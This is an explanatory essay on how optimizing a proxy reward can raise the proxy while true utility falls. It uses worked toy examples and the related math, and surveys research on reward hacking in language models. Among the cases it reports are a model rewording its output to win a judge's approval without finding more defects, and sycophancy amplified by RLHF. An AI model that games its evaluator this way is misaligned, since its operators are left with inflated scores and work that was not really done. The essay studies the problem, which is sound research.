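# Why a proxy reward can keep rising while true utility falls

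## Two scores for one set of choices

A proxy reward is a score that somebody optimizes in place of what they actually want, which is the true utility. People pick a proxy because it usually agrees well enough with true utility at the start, but an optimizer that responds only to the proxy can keep raising it after true utility has levelled off or begun to fall. Social scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimization, and they encounter it constantly because good judgements are expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clinical notes drafted by a language model. Having a physician review them is too expensive to do at scale, so developers train the model against an automated judge.

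Suppose an education authority judges a school by its test results, and the school has one free lesson a week to fill. The school has two possible actions, teaching the course or drilling pupils on old exam papers. A lesson of teaching adds 4 points to the test result and 4 points' worth of learning, on a scale that makes the two comparable. A drill lesson adds 7 points to the result and 1 to learning. Let r(a) be action a's effect on the test result, the proxy reward, and u(a) its effect on learning, the true utility.

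A policy assigns a probability to each action. If the school teaches in 80% of its free lessons and drills in the rest, its average proxy reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6, and its average true utility is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. These averages are the expected values E[r] and E[u], calculated by multiplying each action's score by its probability and adding the results. If the school changes to an even split, E[r] rises to 5.5 while E[u] falls to 2.5.

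Every policy has an average r and an average u, because both score the same actions, but only r determines how the policy changes. A head teacher who looks only at results moves lessons towards drilling because r gives it a 7, and the 1 from u has no influence on the decision. With two actions, average true utility can move in only one direction as drilling becomes more common. It takes at least three actions for it to rise and then fall.

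### Optimization pressure

The base policy, b(a), is the policy before any optimization, which here is the 80/20 split. Optimization pressure is how strongly the optimizer shifts the policy towards actions with high r. Two ways of applying this pressure have exact formulas, and most of the theory uses one of them.

Tilting multiplies each base probability by exp(β r(a)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

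p(a) = b(a) exp(β r(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of b(a) exp(β r(a)) over all actions.

At β = 0 nothing changes, and a larger β means more pressure. Drilling outscores teaching by 3 points, so tilting multiplies the odds of drilling by exp(3β), and a β of about 0.46 turns an 80/20 split into an even one. The formula is old. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax policy, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the formula.

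Best-of-n draws n actions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When no two actions tie, the probabilities are, in the form that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses,

p(a) = F(a)ⁿ − G(a)ⁿ,

where F(a) is the base probability of drawing a or something that scores lower, and G(a) the base probability of drawing something that scores lower. With n = 3 the school teaches only if all three draws come up "teach", which happens 0.8³ = 51% of the time. So three draws do roughly the work of β = 0.46. Raising β or n never lowers E[r].

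How far has the policy moved? The usual measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

KL(p‖b) = the sum of p(a) log(p(a) / b(a)) over all actions.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as p comes to favour actions that b seldom takes. If b splits 80/20 and p splits evenly, it is 0.22, using natural logarithms. Many papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), give the KL for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats that expression as an upper bound, which can be loose in a small example. For the school's three draws, the formula gives 0.43, but the real figure is 0.21. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n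 does.

Tilting has a special status among all the ways of moving a policy. No policy that stays as close to the base policy in KL has a higher average proxy reward. The reason is one line of algebra. For any policy q, with p the tilted policy,

E_q[r] − KL(q‖b)/β = (log Z − KL(q‖p))/β.

The left side is q's average proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p) is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So only the tilted policy maximizes the left side. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove the result in this form, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves the version with a hard limit on KL. In practice, nobody can compute the exact tilt for a language model, because Z sums over every text the model could write. Best-of-n is easy to run but can fall short of the best tradeoff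 between proxy reward and KL. In the example that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots, it comes close only at around 50 draws.

The formula trades off proxy reward r against distance. It does not include true utility u, so a policy can make the best available tradeoff between r and distance and still do terribly on u.

### Three meanings of "diverge"

People who say that a proxy and true utility diverge may mean that the gap between their averages, E[r] minus E[u], grows. They may instead mean that average true utility falls from its peak, or that it falls below where it started. These claims need different evidence.

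Suppose both averages start at 3. Optimization pressure raises E[r] to 8, while E[u] rises to 5 and then falls to 4. The gap has grown and true utility has fallen from its peak, but the optimized policy still beats the base policy. The school would have done better to leave its timetable alone only if E[u] had fallen below 3. While E[r] keeps rising, any fall in E[u] below its starting value is also a fall from its peak, and any fall from its peak widens the gap. But the gap can also widen while E[u] is rising, and E[u] can fall from its peak without falling below its starting value.

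A gap does not by itself indicate harm. If the examiners mark generously, so that r(a) = u(a) + 5 for every action, the gap is 5 under every policy. Under tilting, every action's weight gains the same factor, exp(5β), which cancels in the rescaling. Under best-of-n, the constant does not change the ranking of the draws. The optimizer therefore picks the same policies it would have picked using u. Wahi makes the same point and adds that the gap depends on the proxy's units and zero point, so it is meaningful only where both scores share a declared scale. Subtracting the gap under the base policy removes the constant but does not resolve the difference in units. Reward models (networks that developers train to predict human preferences) also have no natural zero, which is why Gao and colleagues shift their scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

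Real school data show a growing gap between two test scores, but they don't show that pupils learned less. American states test nearly all pupils in certain grades and hold schools accountable for the results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of pupils, with little at stake for any one school. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares two-year trends on these tests between 2009 and 2024 and finds that state test trends exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. It also estimates a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two sets of trends, which means that where state results improved more, NAEP results tended to improve more too. Gaming may not explain the whole gap. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) finds considerable score inflation in several states, but in Texas, differences in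 skills and format between the exams could explain fourth graders' excess gains, though not eighth graders' gains over time.

Wahi describes a purer case from a production system. A single change to a language model's instructions, which had it adopt vocabulary that an automated judge scored highly, raised its pass rate with that judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's actual job was to find defects, and its precision at this did not change. The proxy therefore rose sharply while true utility, as far as precision captures it, stayed the same.

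*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as a fall from the peak, where average true reward drops beyond some threshold of optimization pressure while average proxy reward and KL keep rising. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the term for a fall below the true reward of the base policy. The base policy is a natural threshold because it separates merely mediocre results from those that are worse than not optimizing at all. The paper also requires that proxy and true reward correlate under the base policy. Without this requirement, optimizing r = −u would always count as hacking, even though nobody would call r a proxy for u.

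One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Training on speed alone produced cars that blocked the on-ramps. Motorway traffic then flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

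A system whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above its base policy's is thus hacking under Khalaf and colleagues' definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues'. Surveys blur the distinction further. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" and treats long-windedness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as ways of exploiting it, but its account of hacking also requires true reward to fall. Reports of "hacking" are hard to compare unless they give the average proxy reward and average true reward before and after optimization.

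### What stands in for true utility

Nobody can look up the value of u directly, although the discussion so far has assumed that somebody could. Wahi calls true reward an idealization, which researchers approximate with independently written tests, expert review or another imperfect instrument. For the state tests, NAEP serves as that approximation. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and they concede that this misses a further error, the difference between the labels people give and what they intend.

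The stand-in for true utility is also a proxy, and it can fail in the same way. It is informative mainly because no policy has been optimized against it yet. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, but decided against training a policy on it for comparison because they found that a policy could hack it too under enough optimization pressure.

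Checking the proxy against a better measurement beforehand is of limited help if the check uses only actions from the base policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model in which good outputs score 0 on both the proxy and true utility, while rare bad outputs have a true utility of −1 and are overrated by the proxy. Suppose the base policy produces a bad output once in a hundred draws and the proxy gives it +1. The proxy's mean squared error on base-policy outputs is then only 0.04. But tilting the policy with β = 4.6 makes half of all outputs bad, which lowers average true utility from −0.01 to −0.5.

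### Where the idea comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more it corrupts the process it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think Campbell arguably came first. Gao and colleagues trace the version most people quote, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

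Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse comes from noise in estimates. If ten schools are equally good, for example, the one with the best results this year was probably lucky. Selecting for a high proxy reward likewise tends to favor choices whose proxy reward overstates their true utility, so an optimizer can do damage without any intent to harm.

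Manheim and Garrabrant, developing an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, split the law into four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches extreme values of the proxy, where its ordinary relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link, as when a teacher alters the marks.
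- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own respond to the proxy, as in the story of colonial India where people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

A list that gives each action one fixed r and one fixed u can represent regressional, extremal and causal failures. Altering the marks, for example, is another action on the list, with a high r and a u of zero. Adversarial failures fit less well, because the scores can change as other people react to the policy.

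## A three-action example, worked through

With a third action and new scores, the school example shows average true utility rising and then falling. In an ordinary lesson, pupils do homework under supervision. In a good lesson, a teacher covers the course, which improves both learning and test results. The third action is an exploit, meaning an action that earns a high proxy reward without delivering what the proxy is meant to track. The school obtains the exam questions and has pupils memorize the answers. All scores are relative to an ordinary lesson.

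| Action | Base probability b | Proxy reward r | True utility u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The exploit has negative true utility because pupils learn less from memorizing answers than from an hour of homework. Otherwise the proxy is reasonable. It agrees exactly with true utility on 99% of the lessons the school gives at the start, and its correlation with true utility under the base policy is 0.58, which is high enough to meet Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation requirement.

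### Turning up the pressure

Let t = exp(β), so that t = 1 means no pressure. Tilting leaves an ordinary lesson's weight unchanged, multiplies a good lesson's weight by t, and multiplies the exploit's by t². The three weights are therefore 0.90, 0.09t and 0.01t².

At t = 3 the weights are 0.90, 0.27 and 0.09, which add up to 1.26. Dividing each by 1.26 gives probabilities of 0.714, 0.214 and 0.071. Then

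E[r] = 0 × 0.714 + 1 × 0.214 + 2 × 0.071 = 0.36

E[u] = 0 × 0.714 + 1 × 0.214 − 1 × 0.071 = 0.14.

The same arithmetic at other pressures gives this table.

| t | P(ordinary) | P(good) | P(exploit) | E[r] | E[u] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.04 | −0.04 |
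| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.90 | −0.83 |

Average proxy reward rises in every row. Average true utility rises, turns, and ends far below where it started. For any t,

E[u] = (9t − t²) / (90 + 9t + t²),

and setting the derivative to zero gives t² + 10t − 45 = 0. The positive root, t = √70 − 5 ≈ 3.37, is the turning point, where E[u] is about 0.144. E[u] is back at its starting value of 0.08 when t = 20/3, reaches zero at t = 9, and approaches −1 as t grows without limit. In terms of β, the turning point is at 1.21, the return to the start at 1.90 and the zero at 2.20.

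Because an ordinary lesson has a true utility of 0, E[u] is the probability of a good lesson minus the probability of the exploit. Between t = 1 and t = 3, good lessons gain 12 percentage points and the exploit gains 6, both by displacing ordinary lessons, so E[u] rises. Between t = 3 and t = 5, good lessons gain 7 points but the exploit gains 8, so E[u] falls slightly. Between t = 5 and t = 10, good lessons gain 4 points and the exploit gains 20. After that, few ordinary lessons remain, and the exploit displaces good lessons too.

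So good lessons are still becoming more common when average true utility starts to fall, and their share keeps growing until t is about 9.5, when E[u] is already negative. A head teacher who monitored the policy by counting good lessons would keep seeing improvement long after the policy had started getting worse. Watching the proxy would not help either, since E[r] rises smoothly, from 0.40 when E[u] peaks to 0.77 when E[u] is back where it started and 0.96 when E[u] reaches zero.

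The rise in average true utility by t = 3 also hides the fact that the school now uses the exploit seven times as often as it did at the start. If a single leaked exam paper could get the school closed down, a true utility of −1 understates the harm, and the turning point should come earlier.

All three meanings of "diverge" from the previous section appear in this example, each at a different pressure. The gap between average proxy reward and average true utility is three times the probability of the exploit, so it widens from the first step. Average true utility peaks at t ≈ 3.37 and drops below the base policy's level at t = 20/3.

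At the turning point, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.21. Tilting on u instead of r could have reached an average true utility of 0.32 at the same divergence, more than twice the highest value on the r path. Stopping at the turning point avoids the decline but does not recover the utility already lost to the proxy's error.

### Changing one number at a time

Suppose the exploit is one lesson in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, and good lessons take up the difference. Average true utility then peaks at 0.78, at t ≈ 63, and falls to zero at t = 999. This proxy is much better to optimize against, but the end point is still −1. That end point is also closer than the values of t suggest, because t grows exponentially with β. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer raises the β at which E[u] reaches zero only from 2.2 to 6.9.

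*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds the same sensitivity to rare outputs in sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's false belief. Training that makes sycophantic answers less common under light pressure can make them more common under heavy pressure if a few of those answers score extremely highly. The paper also notes that pressure amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one.

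Tilting cannot create an action either. If the exploit's base probability were exactly zero, multiplying it by t² would leave it at zero. This is less reassuring for language models than for schools. As Wahi notes, a standard language model with no hard restrictions on its output gives positive probability to every text of permitted length, even if most would never appear in a practical number of samples.

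Changing the exploit's proxy reward matters much more than changing its frequency. If the reward is cut from 2 to 1, the exploit ties with a good lesson. Both weights then grow by the same factor, so good lessons stay nine times as common as the exploit at every pressure, and average true utility rises steadily towards 0.8. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state the general rule, already known, that two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other under tilting as they had under the base policy. They apply it to automatic graders that only pass or fail an answer. Every accepted answer gets the same reward, so tilting on the grader's verdict filters out rejected answers without changing the mix of right and wrong among the accepted ones. The fall in the three-action table therefore requires a proxy that scores the exploit higher than the good action,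 not just one that scores them equally.

Swapping the true utilities of the good lesson and the exploit makes E[u] fall from −0.08 to −0.144 and then rise towards 1. An operator who stopped when E[u] first fell would miss all of the later gain. Khalaf and colleagues call this shape "reward grokking" and list it as one of four that average true reward can take. The others are steady improvement (as with the tied exploit), a rise followed by a fall (as in the original table), and decline from the start.

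### Two published examples

Wahi's illustration has five outputs and two alternative proxies, A and B, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

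Proxy A is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of the base policy's output, but it has large errors on d and e. Tilting on proxy A raises average true reward from 0.3085 to about 0.666 near β = 6, where the policy chooses c, the best output, 55% of the time. By β = 20, where Wahi's sweep ends, d and e together have 80% of the probability, and average true reward has fallen to 0.398, while average proxy reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.92.

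At that point the policy is well past its peak but still better than the base policy. If we carry Wahi's formula further, true reward drops below its starting value at a β of about 25 and then approaches 0.1, the true reward of output e.

Proxy B's large error is on output a, which is worthless and makes up half of the base policy's output. True reward declines from the start and is about 0.095 at β = 20, a loss of more than two thirds, while average proxy reward rises only from 0.75 to 0.89. A modest proxy gain can therefore accompany a severe loss of true reward. Proxy A is still more worrying, because its error is harder to detect in advance. Its correlation with true reward under the base policy is 0.93, so it would pass most checks a developer might run beforehand. The correlation for proxy B is negative, about −0.43. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as a proxy at all, and anyone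 who read a handful of ordinary outputs would notice the problem.

The other example comes from an appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Gans (2026). The paper is about when developers should build preferences into a model during training and when they should leave them to be applied afterwards. The example has three outputs. True utility is the probability that an output is acceptable. The proxy is a weighted average of acceptability (60%) and a spurious feature (40%), which raters reward even though it has no real connection with acceptability.

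| Output | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability is 0.743 under the base policy. The third output has the highest proxy reward, so enough optimization pressure puts nearly all the probability on it, and average acceptability falls towards 0.4. Gans gives these two values and argues by continuity that, beyond some pressure, the optimized policy is worse than the base policy.

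Between these two endpoints, acceptability first rises to about 0.862, at β ≈ 29, and does not drop below its starting value until β ≈ 121. This happens because output 1's proxy reward is 0.14 higher than output 2's, but output 3's is only 0.02 higher than output 1's. Tilting therefore makes the mediocre output 2 rare long before it makes the exploit, output 3, common. This flawed proxy works well over a wide range of pressures, even though it would seem useless to someone who saw only the limit.

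The published examples can now be set beside the school's.

| Example | Correlation under base policy | E[u] at start | Highest E[u] | E[u] in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.144 | −1 |
| Wahi, proxy A | 0.93 | 0.309 | 0.666 | 0.1 |
| Wahi, proxy B | −0.43 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Gans | 0.88 | 0.743 | 0.862 | 0.4 |

In each case, true utility converges to that of the action with the highest proxy reward. The other actions affect how true utility changes along the way, but not its limit. In all three cases where r and u were positively correlated under the base policy, true utility rose at first, because the covariance of r and u sets the direction of the first small step, but the correlation did not protect against a later fall. Best-of-n also ends at the top-scoring action in these examples, though it follows a different path.

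### What a small table can prove

The school's table shows that optimizing a proxy can produce a worse result than not optimizing, even when the proxy correlates with true utility and the optimizer does raise the proxy. No real school has only three possible lessons, but that doesn't matter, because one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that this can't happen.

The table also shows that the failure requires only a change in the probabilities, since each action keeps the same r and u throughout. Nobody in the example learns to cheat or hides anything, and the examiners do not become worse at marking. Wahi argues more generally that an optimizer does not need to represent the evaluator's weakness, because favouring high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on those that exploit it. The example does not rule out deception in real systems, but it does show that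 a rising proxy and a falling true utility are not, by themselves, evidence of it.

The table cannot show how often this happens. Whoever writes such an example picks the numbers, and could just as easily pick ones that make the proxy harmless, as in the case of the tied exploit. Wahi says the five-output model is not evidence of how frequent or severe reward hacking is in deployed language models. To assess a particular system, we would need to know how often its base policy produces exploits, how much they outscore good outputs, and how strongly its developers intend to optimize the proxy.

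The example can still offer what philosophers of science call "how-possibly" understanding, as opposed to "how-actually" understanding. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that important examples of toy models that stand on their own are sometimes best read as giving this kind of understanding. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* disputes that very simple models teach us even this much about the world. It argues that their defenders overstate what such models can show and fail to explain which features of a model we are supposed to learn from. The objection is strong against anyone who uses the school's table to make a prediction about a real system, but much weaker against the counterexample, which is arithmetic and does not need to resemble anything real.

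Another reason for caution is that tilting idealizes training. Li and colleagues tested how closely training matches it by training a small neural network on 64 single-digit multiplication questions, with a grader that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Exact tilting would have kept the share of accepted answers that were wrong at its starting value of about 13%. When each question had its own acceptable wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer to all 64 questions, the share averaged 16%, with wide variation between runs, and at a learning rate three times higher it rose by 60 percentage points. The questions share the network's parameters, so rewarding an answer to one question also makes that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. An exploit whose share would stay constant under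 exact tilting can therefore spread or die out in practice.

Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some published studies find that training only preserves the base model's existing hacking, while others find that training amplifies it. Measured hacking rates do vary between models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a related model tuned with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models.

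## What moves each average, and when true utility turns

The tables above give E[r] and E[u] at a few pressures. Differentiating each average with respect to pressure gives its rate of change at any pressure, and shows why tilting can only raise E[r], while E[u] can rise and then fall.

### The covariance rule

Under tilting, an action's weight before rescaling is b(a) exp(β r(a)). If β rises slightly, that weight grows at a rate of r(a) times itself, and Z, the sum of all the weights, grows at a rate of E[r] times itself. An action's probability is its weight divided by Z, so

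dp(a)/dβ = p(a) (r(a) − E[r]).

An action gains probability while its proxy reward is above the current average, E[r], and loses probability once the average rises above it. The share of good lessons, whose proxy reward is 1, therefore peaks at t ≈ 9.5, when E[r] reaches 1.

Now take any score f that gives each action a fixed number. Multiplying the equation by f(a) and adding over all actions gives

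dE[f]/dβ = E[f r] − E[f] E[r] = Cov(f, r).

The covariance is positive when actions with above-average r tend to have above-average f, and negative when they tend to have below-average f. The formula uses the current policy's probabilities throughout, not the base policy's.

Setting f = r turns the covariance into a variance, so dE[r]/dβ = Var(r). A variance is never negative, so E[r] cannot fall as β increases. It stops rising only when all the actions the policy still uses have the same proxy reward. Setting f = u gives dE[u]/dβ = Cov(u, r), which can be positive or negative. A turning point is a pressure at which this covariance changes sign.

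None of this mathematics is new. Shapira and colleagues derive the rule for any bounded measure of a model's behaviour. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives average true reward as an explicit function of the tilting parameter for a finite list of actions, though the printed formula has a stray factor of the parameter in the numerator. The paper's three-action example shows one way an exploit can arise. The actions have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first action with the second a thousand times but with the third only once, and there is a 27% chance that this single comparison favours the third. If it does, the standard way of fitting a reward model scores the third action above the first by an unlimited margin, and heavy optimization settles on the third action, which has a true reward of 0.

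The rule agrees with the school's table.

| t | Var(r) | Cov(u, r) | Correlation of u and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| 3.37 | 0.413 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.554 | −0.105 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.677 | −0.356 | −0.53 |
| 100 | 0.105 | −0.163 | −0.91 |

According to the first row, raising β from 0 to 0.1 should add about 0.0061 to E[u]. The exact increase is 0.0062. The covariance reaches zero at t ≈ 3.37, where E[u] peaks, and is negative from then on.

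Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the change in E[u] per point of E[r], which is also the slope of the regression line of u on r under the current policy. Each extra point of average proxy reward raises average true utility by about 0.52 points at the start, but lowers it by 0.53 points by t = 10. The variance is largest at t ≈ 9.5, so average proxy reward rises fastest per unit of β at a pressure where average true utility is already below zero.

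### Why a correlation measured beforehand fixes only the first step

The starting correlation of 0.58 accurately describes the base policy, but optimization changes the policy. Each action contributes p(a)(u(a) − E[u])(r(a) − E[r]) to the covariance. At t = 1, good lessons outweigh the exploit, +0.074 to −0.020, because they are nine times as common. At t = 10, the exploit contributes −0.33 of the total −0.36.

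Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same process in their traffic simulator. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so stationary cars have almost no effect on the correlation between average speed and short commutes under the base policy. Training on speed leads the policy to stop cars this way, and the correlation no longer holds.

Could one at least watch the covariance and extrapolate its trend? In the school example that would have made things worse. The covariance starts at 0.061 and rises to about 0.067 at t = 1.5 before it begins to shrink. Applying the rule a second time gives the rate at which it changes:

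d²E[u]/dβ² = E[(u − E[u]) (r − E[r])²].

The second derivative depends on the squared distance from the average proxy reward, so rare, very high-scoring actions influence it more than they influence the first derivative. They influence higher derivatives even more. These are also the actions a developer is least likely to have sampled.

The base policy does contain the full answer, but in a different statistic. Shapira and colleagues prove that for any pressure,

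E[u] under the tilted policy − E[u] under the base policy = Cov(u, exp(β r)) / Z,

where the covariance on the right uses the base policy's probabilities. At t = 10, the school's exploit gets a weight of 100 in this covariance, a good lesson 10 and an ordinary lesson 1. The covariance is −0.324, and dividing by Z = 2.8 gives −0.116, which is exactly how far E[u] has fallen from its starting value of 0.08. So the same base policy has a covariance of +0.061 between u and r, and of −0.324 between u and 10ʳ.

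In practice, we have to estimate that second covariance from samples. A sample of a hundred lessons from the school's base policy contains no exploit 37% of the time. In such a sample u equals r for every lesson, so the estimate would predict improvement at every pressure. For the ordinary covariance, Shapira and colleagues guarantee only that, if it is positive under the base policy, the average rises above its initial value over some range of pressures starting from zero. In the school example that range ends at β = 1.90, but we can't determine this number from the correlation.

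A correlation can mislead even about the first step if it mixes different prompts. A language model answers each prompt separately, and tilting changes the odds among answers to the same prompt, so the relevant covariance is the one within prompts. Suppose an easy question has two equally likely answers, one with r = 4 and u = 4, the other with r = 5 and u = 3. A hard question also has two equally likely answers, one with r = 1 and u = 1, the other with r = 2 and u = 0. Over all four answers the correlation between r and u is 0.8, because both scores are higher on the easy question. But on each question the answer with the higher proxy reward has the lower true utility, so average true utility falls from the first step. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that tilting a pooled set of prompts and answers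 can also change how often each prompt appears.

The same paper shows that a version of the rule holds for best-of-n. When the proxy never gives two outputs the same score, best-of-n is a tilt with the logarithm of the proxy rank F(a) in place of r(a) and n − 1 in place of β. If we treat n as continuous, dE[u]/dn is therefore the covariance of u with log F. E[u] under best-of-n also depends on how the proxy orders the outputs, not on the margins between their scores.

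### Price's equation

Biologists have known this formula for decades. Suppose that each action is a type of organism, b(a) is the share of the population that belongs to it, and exp(β r(a)) is its number of offspring. The next generation then has exactly the tilted shares. George Price's equation for natural selection gives the change in the population's average of any trait z, where w is the number of offspring:

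change in average z = Cov(w, z)/E[w] + E[w Δz]/E[w].

The first term measures selection. When the trait is u, this term is the exact formula that Shapira and colleagues prove. The variance identity also has a biological counterpart in Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which says that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. This guarantee doesn't extend to other traits. Selection lowers the average of a trait whenever the trait's covariance with fitness is negative, so it can make a population worse by almost any standard except reproductive success.

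Price's second term covers changes within a type, such as offspring that differ from their parents. It is zero in the school example because every action keeps its scores. It would be nonzero if drill lessons became duller the more often the school held them, or if the examiners changed how they marked in response to the school's behaviour. The covariance would then give only part of the change in E[u].

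### Gradient ascent

Tilting treats the probability of each action as something the optimizer can adjust freely. A neural network instead has parameters θ, and changing one of them usually moves the probabilities of many outputs at once. Training by gradient ascent computes ∇E[r], the list of rates at which E[r] changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. With exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, the averages change over training time s as follows:

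dE[r]/ds = ‖∇E[r]‖²

dE[u]/ds = ∇E[u] · ∇E[r].

The first line is the squared length of a vector, so it cannot be negative. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) uses this to show that average proxy reward never falls in this setting. The second line follows from the chain rule. It is an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are further apart. It has the same role as the covariance under tilting, and it can also change sign as the parameters move.

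The simplest case gives each action its own parameter, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ). The inner product is then

∇E[u] · ∇E[r] = the sum of p(a)² (u(a) − E[u]) (r(a) − E[r]) over all actions.

This is the covariance, but with each probability squared, so rare actions matter much less. At the start of the school example, the exploit's negative contribution cancels 28% of the good lessons' positive contribution under tilting, but only 3% under gradient ascent. An exploit that determines the result under tilting may therefore take a long time to have much effect in training.

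Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only about outputs that are improbable enough at the start, then training on the proxy and training on true reward give nearly the same policy for a given length of time. They call such errors benign. But the permitted initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose a linear softmax policy's outputs have feature vectors of length one and the proxy's errors are of size 1. The bound then guarantees that the two policies stay within one percentage point of each other for one unit of time only if the wrongly scored outputs have a total initial probability below about one in a million. A much better bound may be possible, but this one gives no assurance about long training runs.

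Shang and colleagues' more surprising result is that some errors in the proxy help. In the simplest case above, an action's parameter grows at the rate p(a)(r(a) − E[r]), so a common, mediocre output can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. The policy then stalls near the mediocre output, and they prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score keeps it from gaining probability this way. A step along ∇E[u] gives the largest immediate gain in E[u] for its size, but following that direction at every step is not always the fastest way to a high E[u].

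### When the proxy average itself falls

Real training runs can lower E[r] because they break the assumptions behind both identities. For example, trainers estimate gradients from samples. In the first school, lessons are split 80/20 between teaching (r = 4) and drilling (r = 7). One standard estimator samples a lesson and makes that kind of lesson more likely, in proportion to its score. Both scores are positive, so four times in five the sample is a teaching lesson, and the update moves the policy towards teaching and lowers E[r]. An update that follows a drill lesson moves the log-odds seven times as far in the other direction, so the average update still moves the policy towards drilling. Subtracting the average score from each sample's score fixes this case, but estimates from small samples remain noisy.

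The gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, so a large step can also overshoot a peak and land lower than where it began. Tilting does not have this problem, because its formula is exact at every β.

Many developers also penalize KL divergence from the base policy during training. Gradient ascent then raises E[r] minus the penalty. If the policy has moved further from the base policy than is best for that total, gradient ascent may lower the proxy reward to reduce the penalty.

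Finally, the evaluator may change. If the examiners rewrite the exam so that drilling gains 3 points instead of 7, E[r] drops from 5.5 to 3.5 for a school that splits its free lessons evenly, even if the school changes none of its lessons. This drop is the second term in Price's equation, and it can occur however large the variance in r is.

### How many times can true utility turn?

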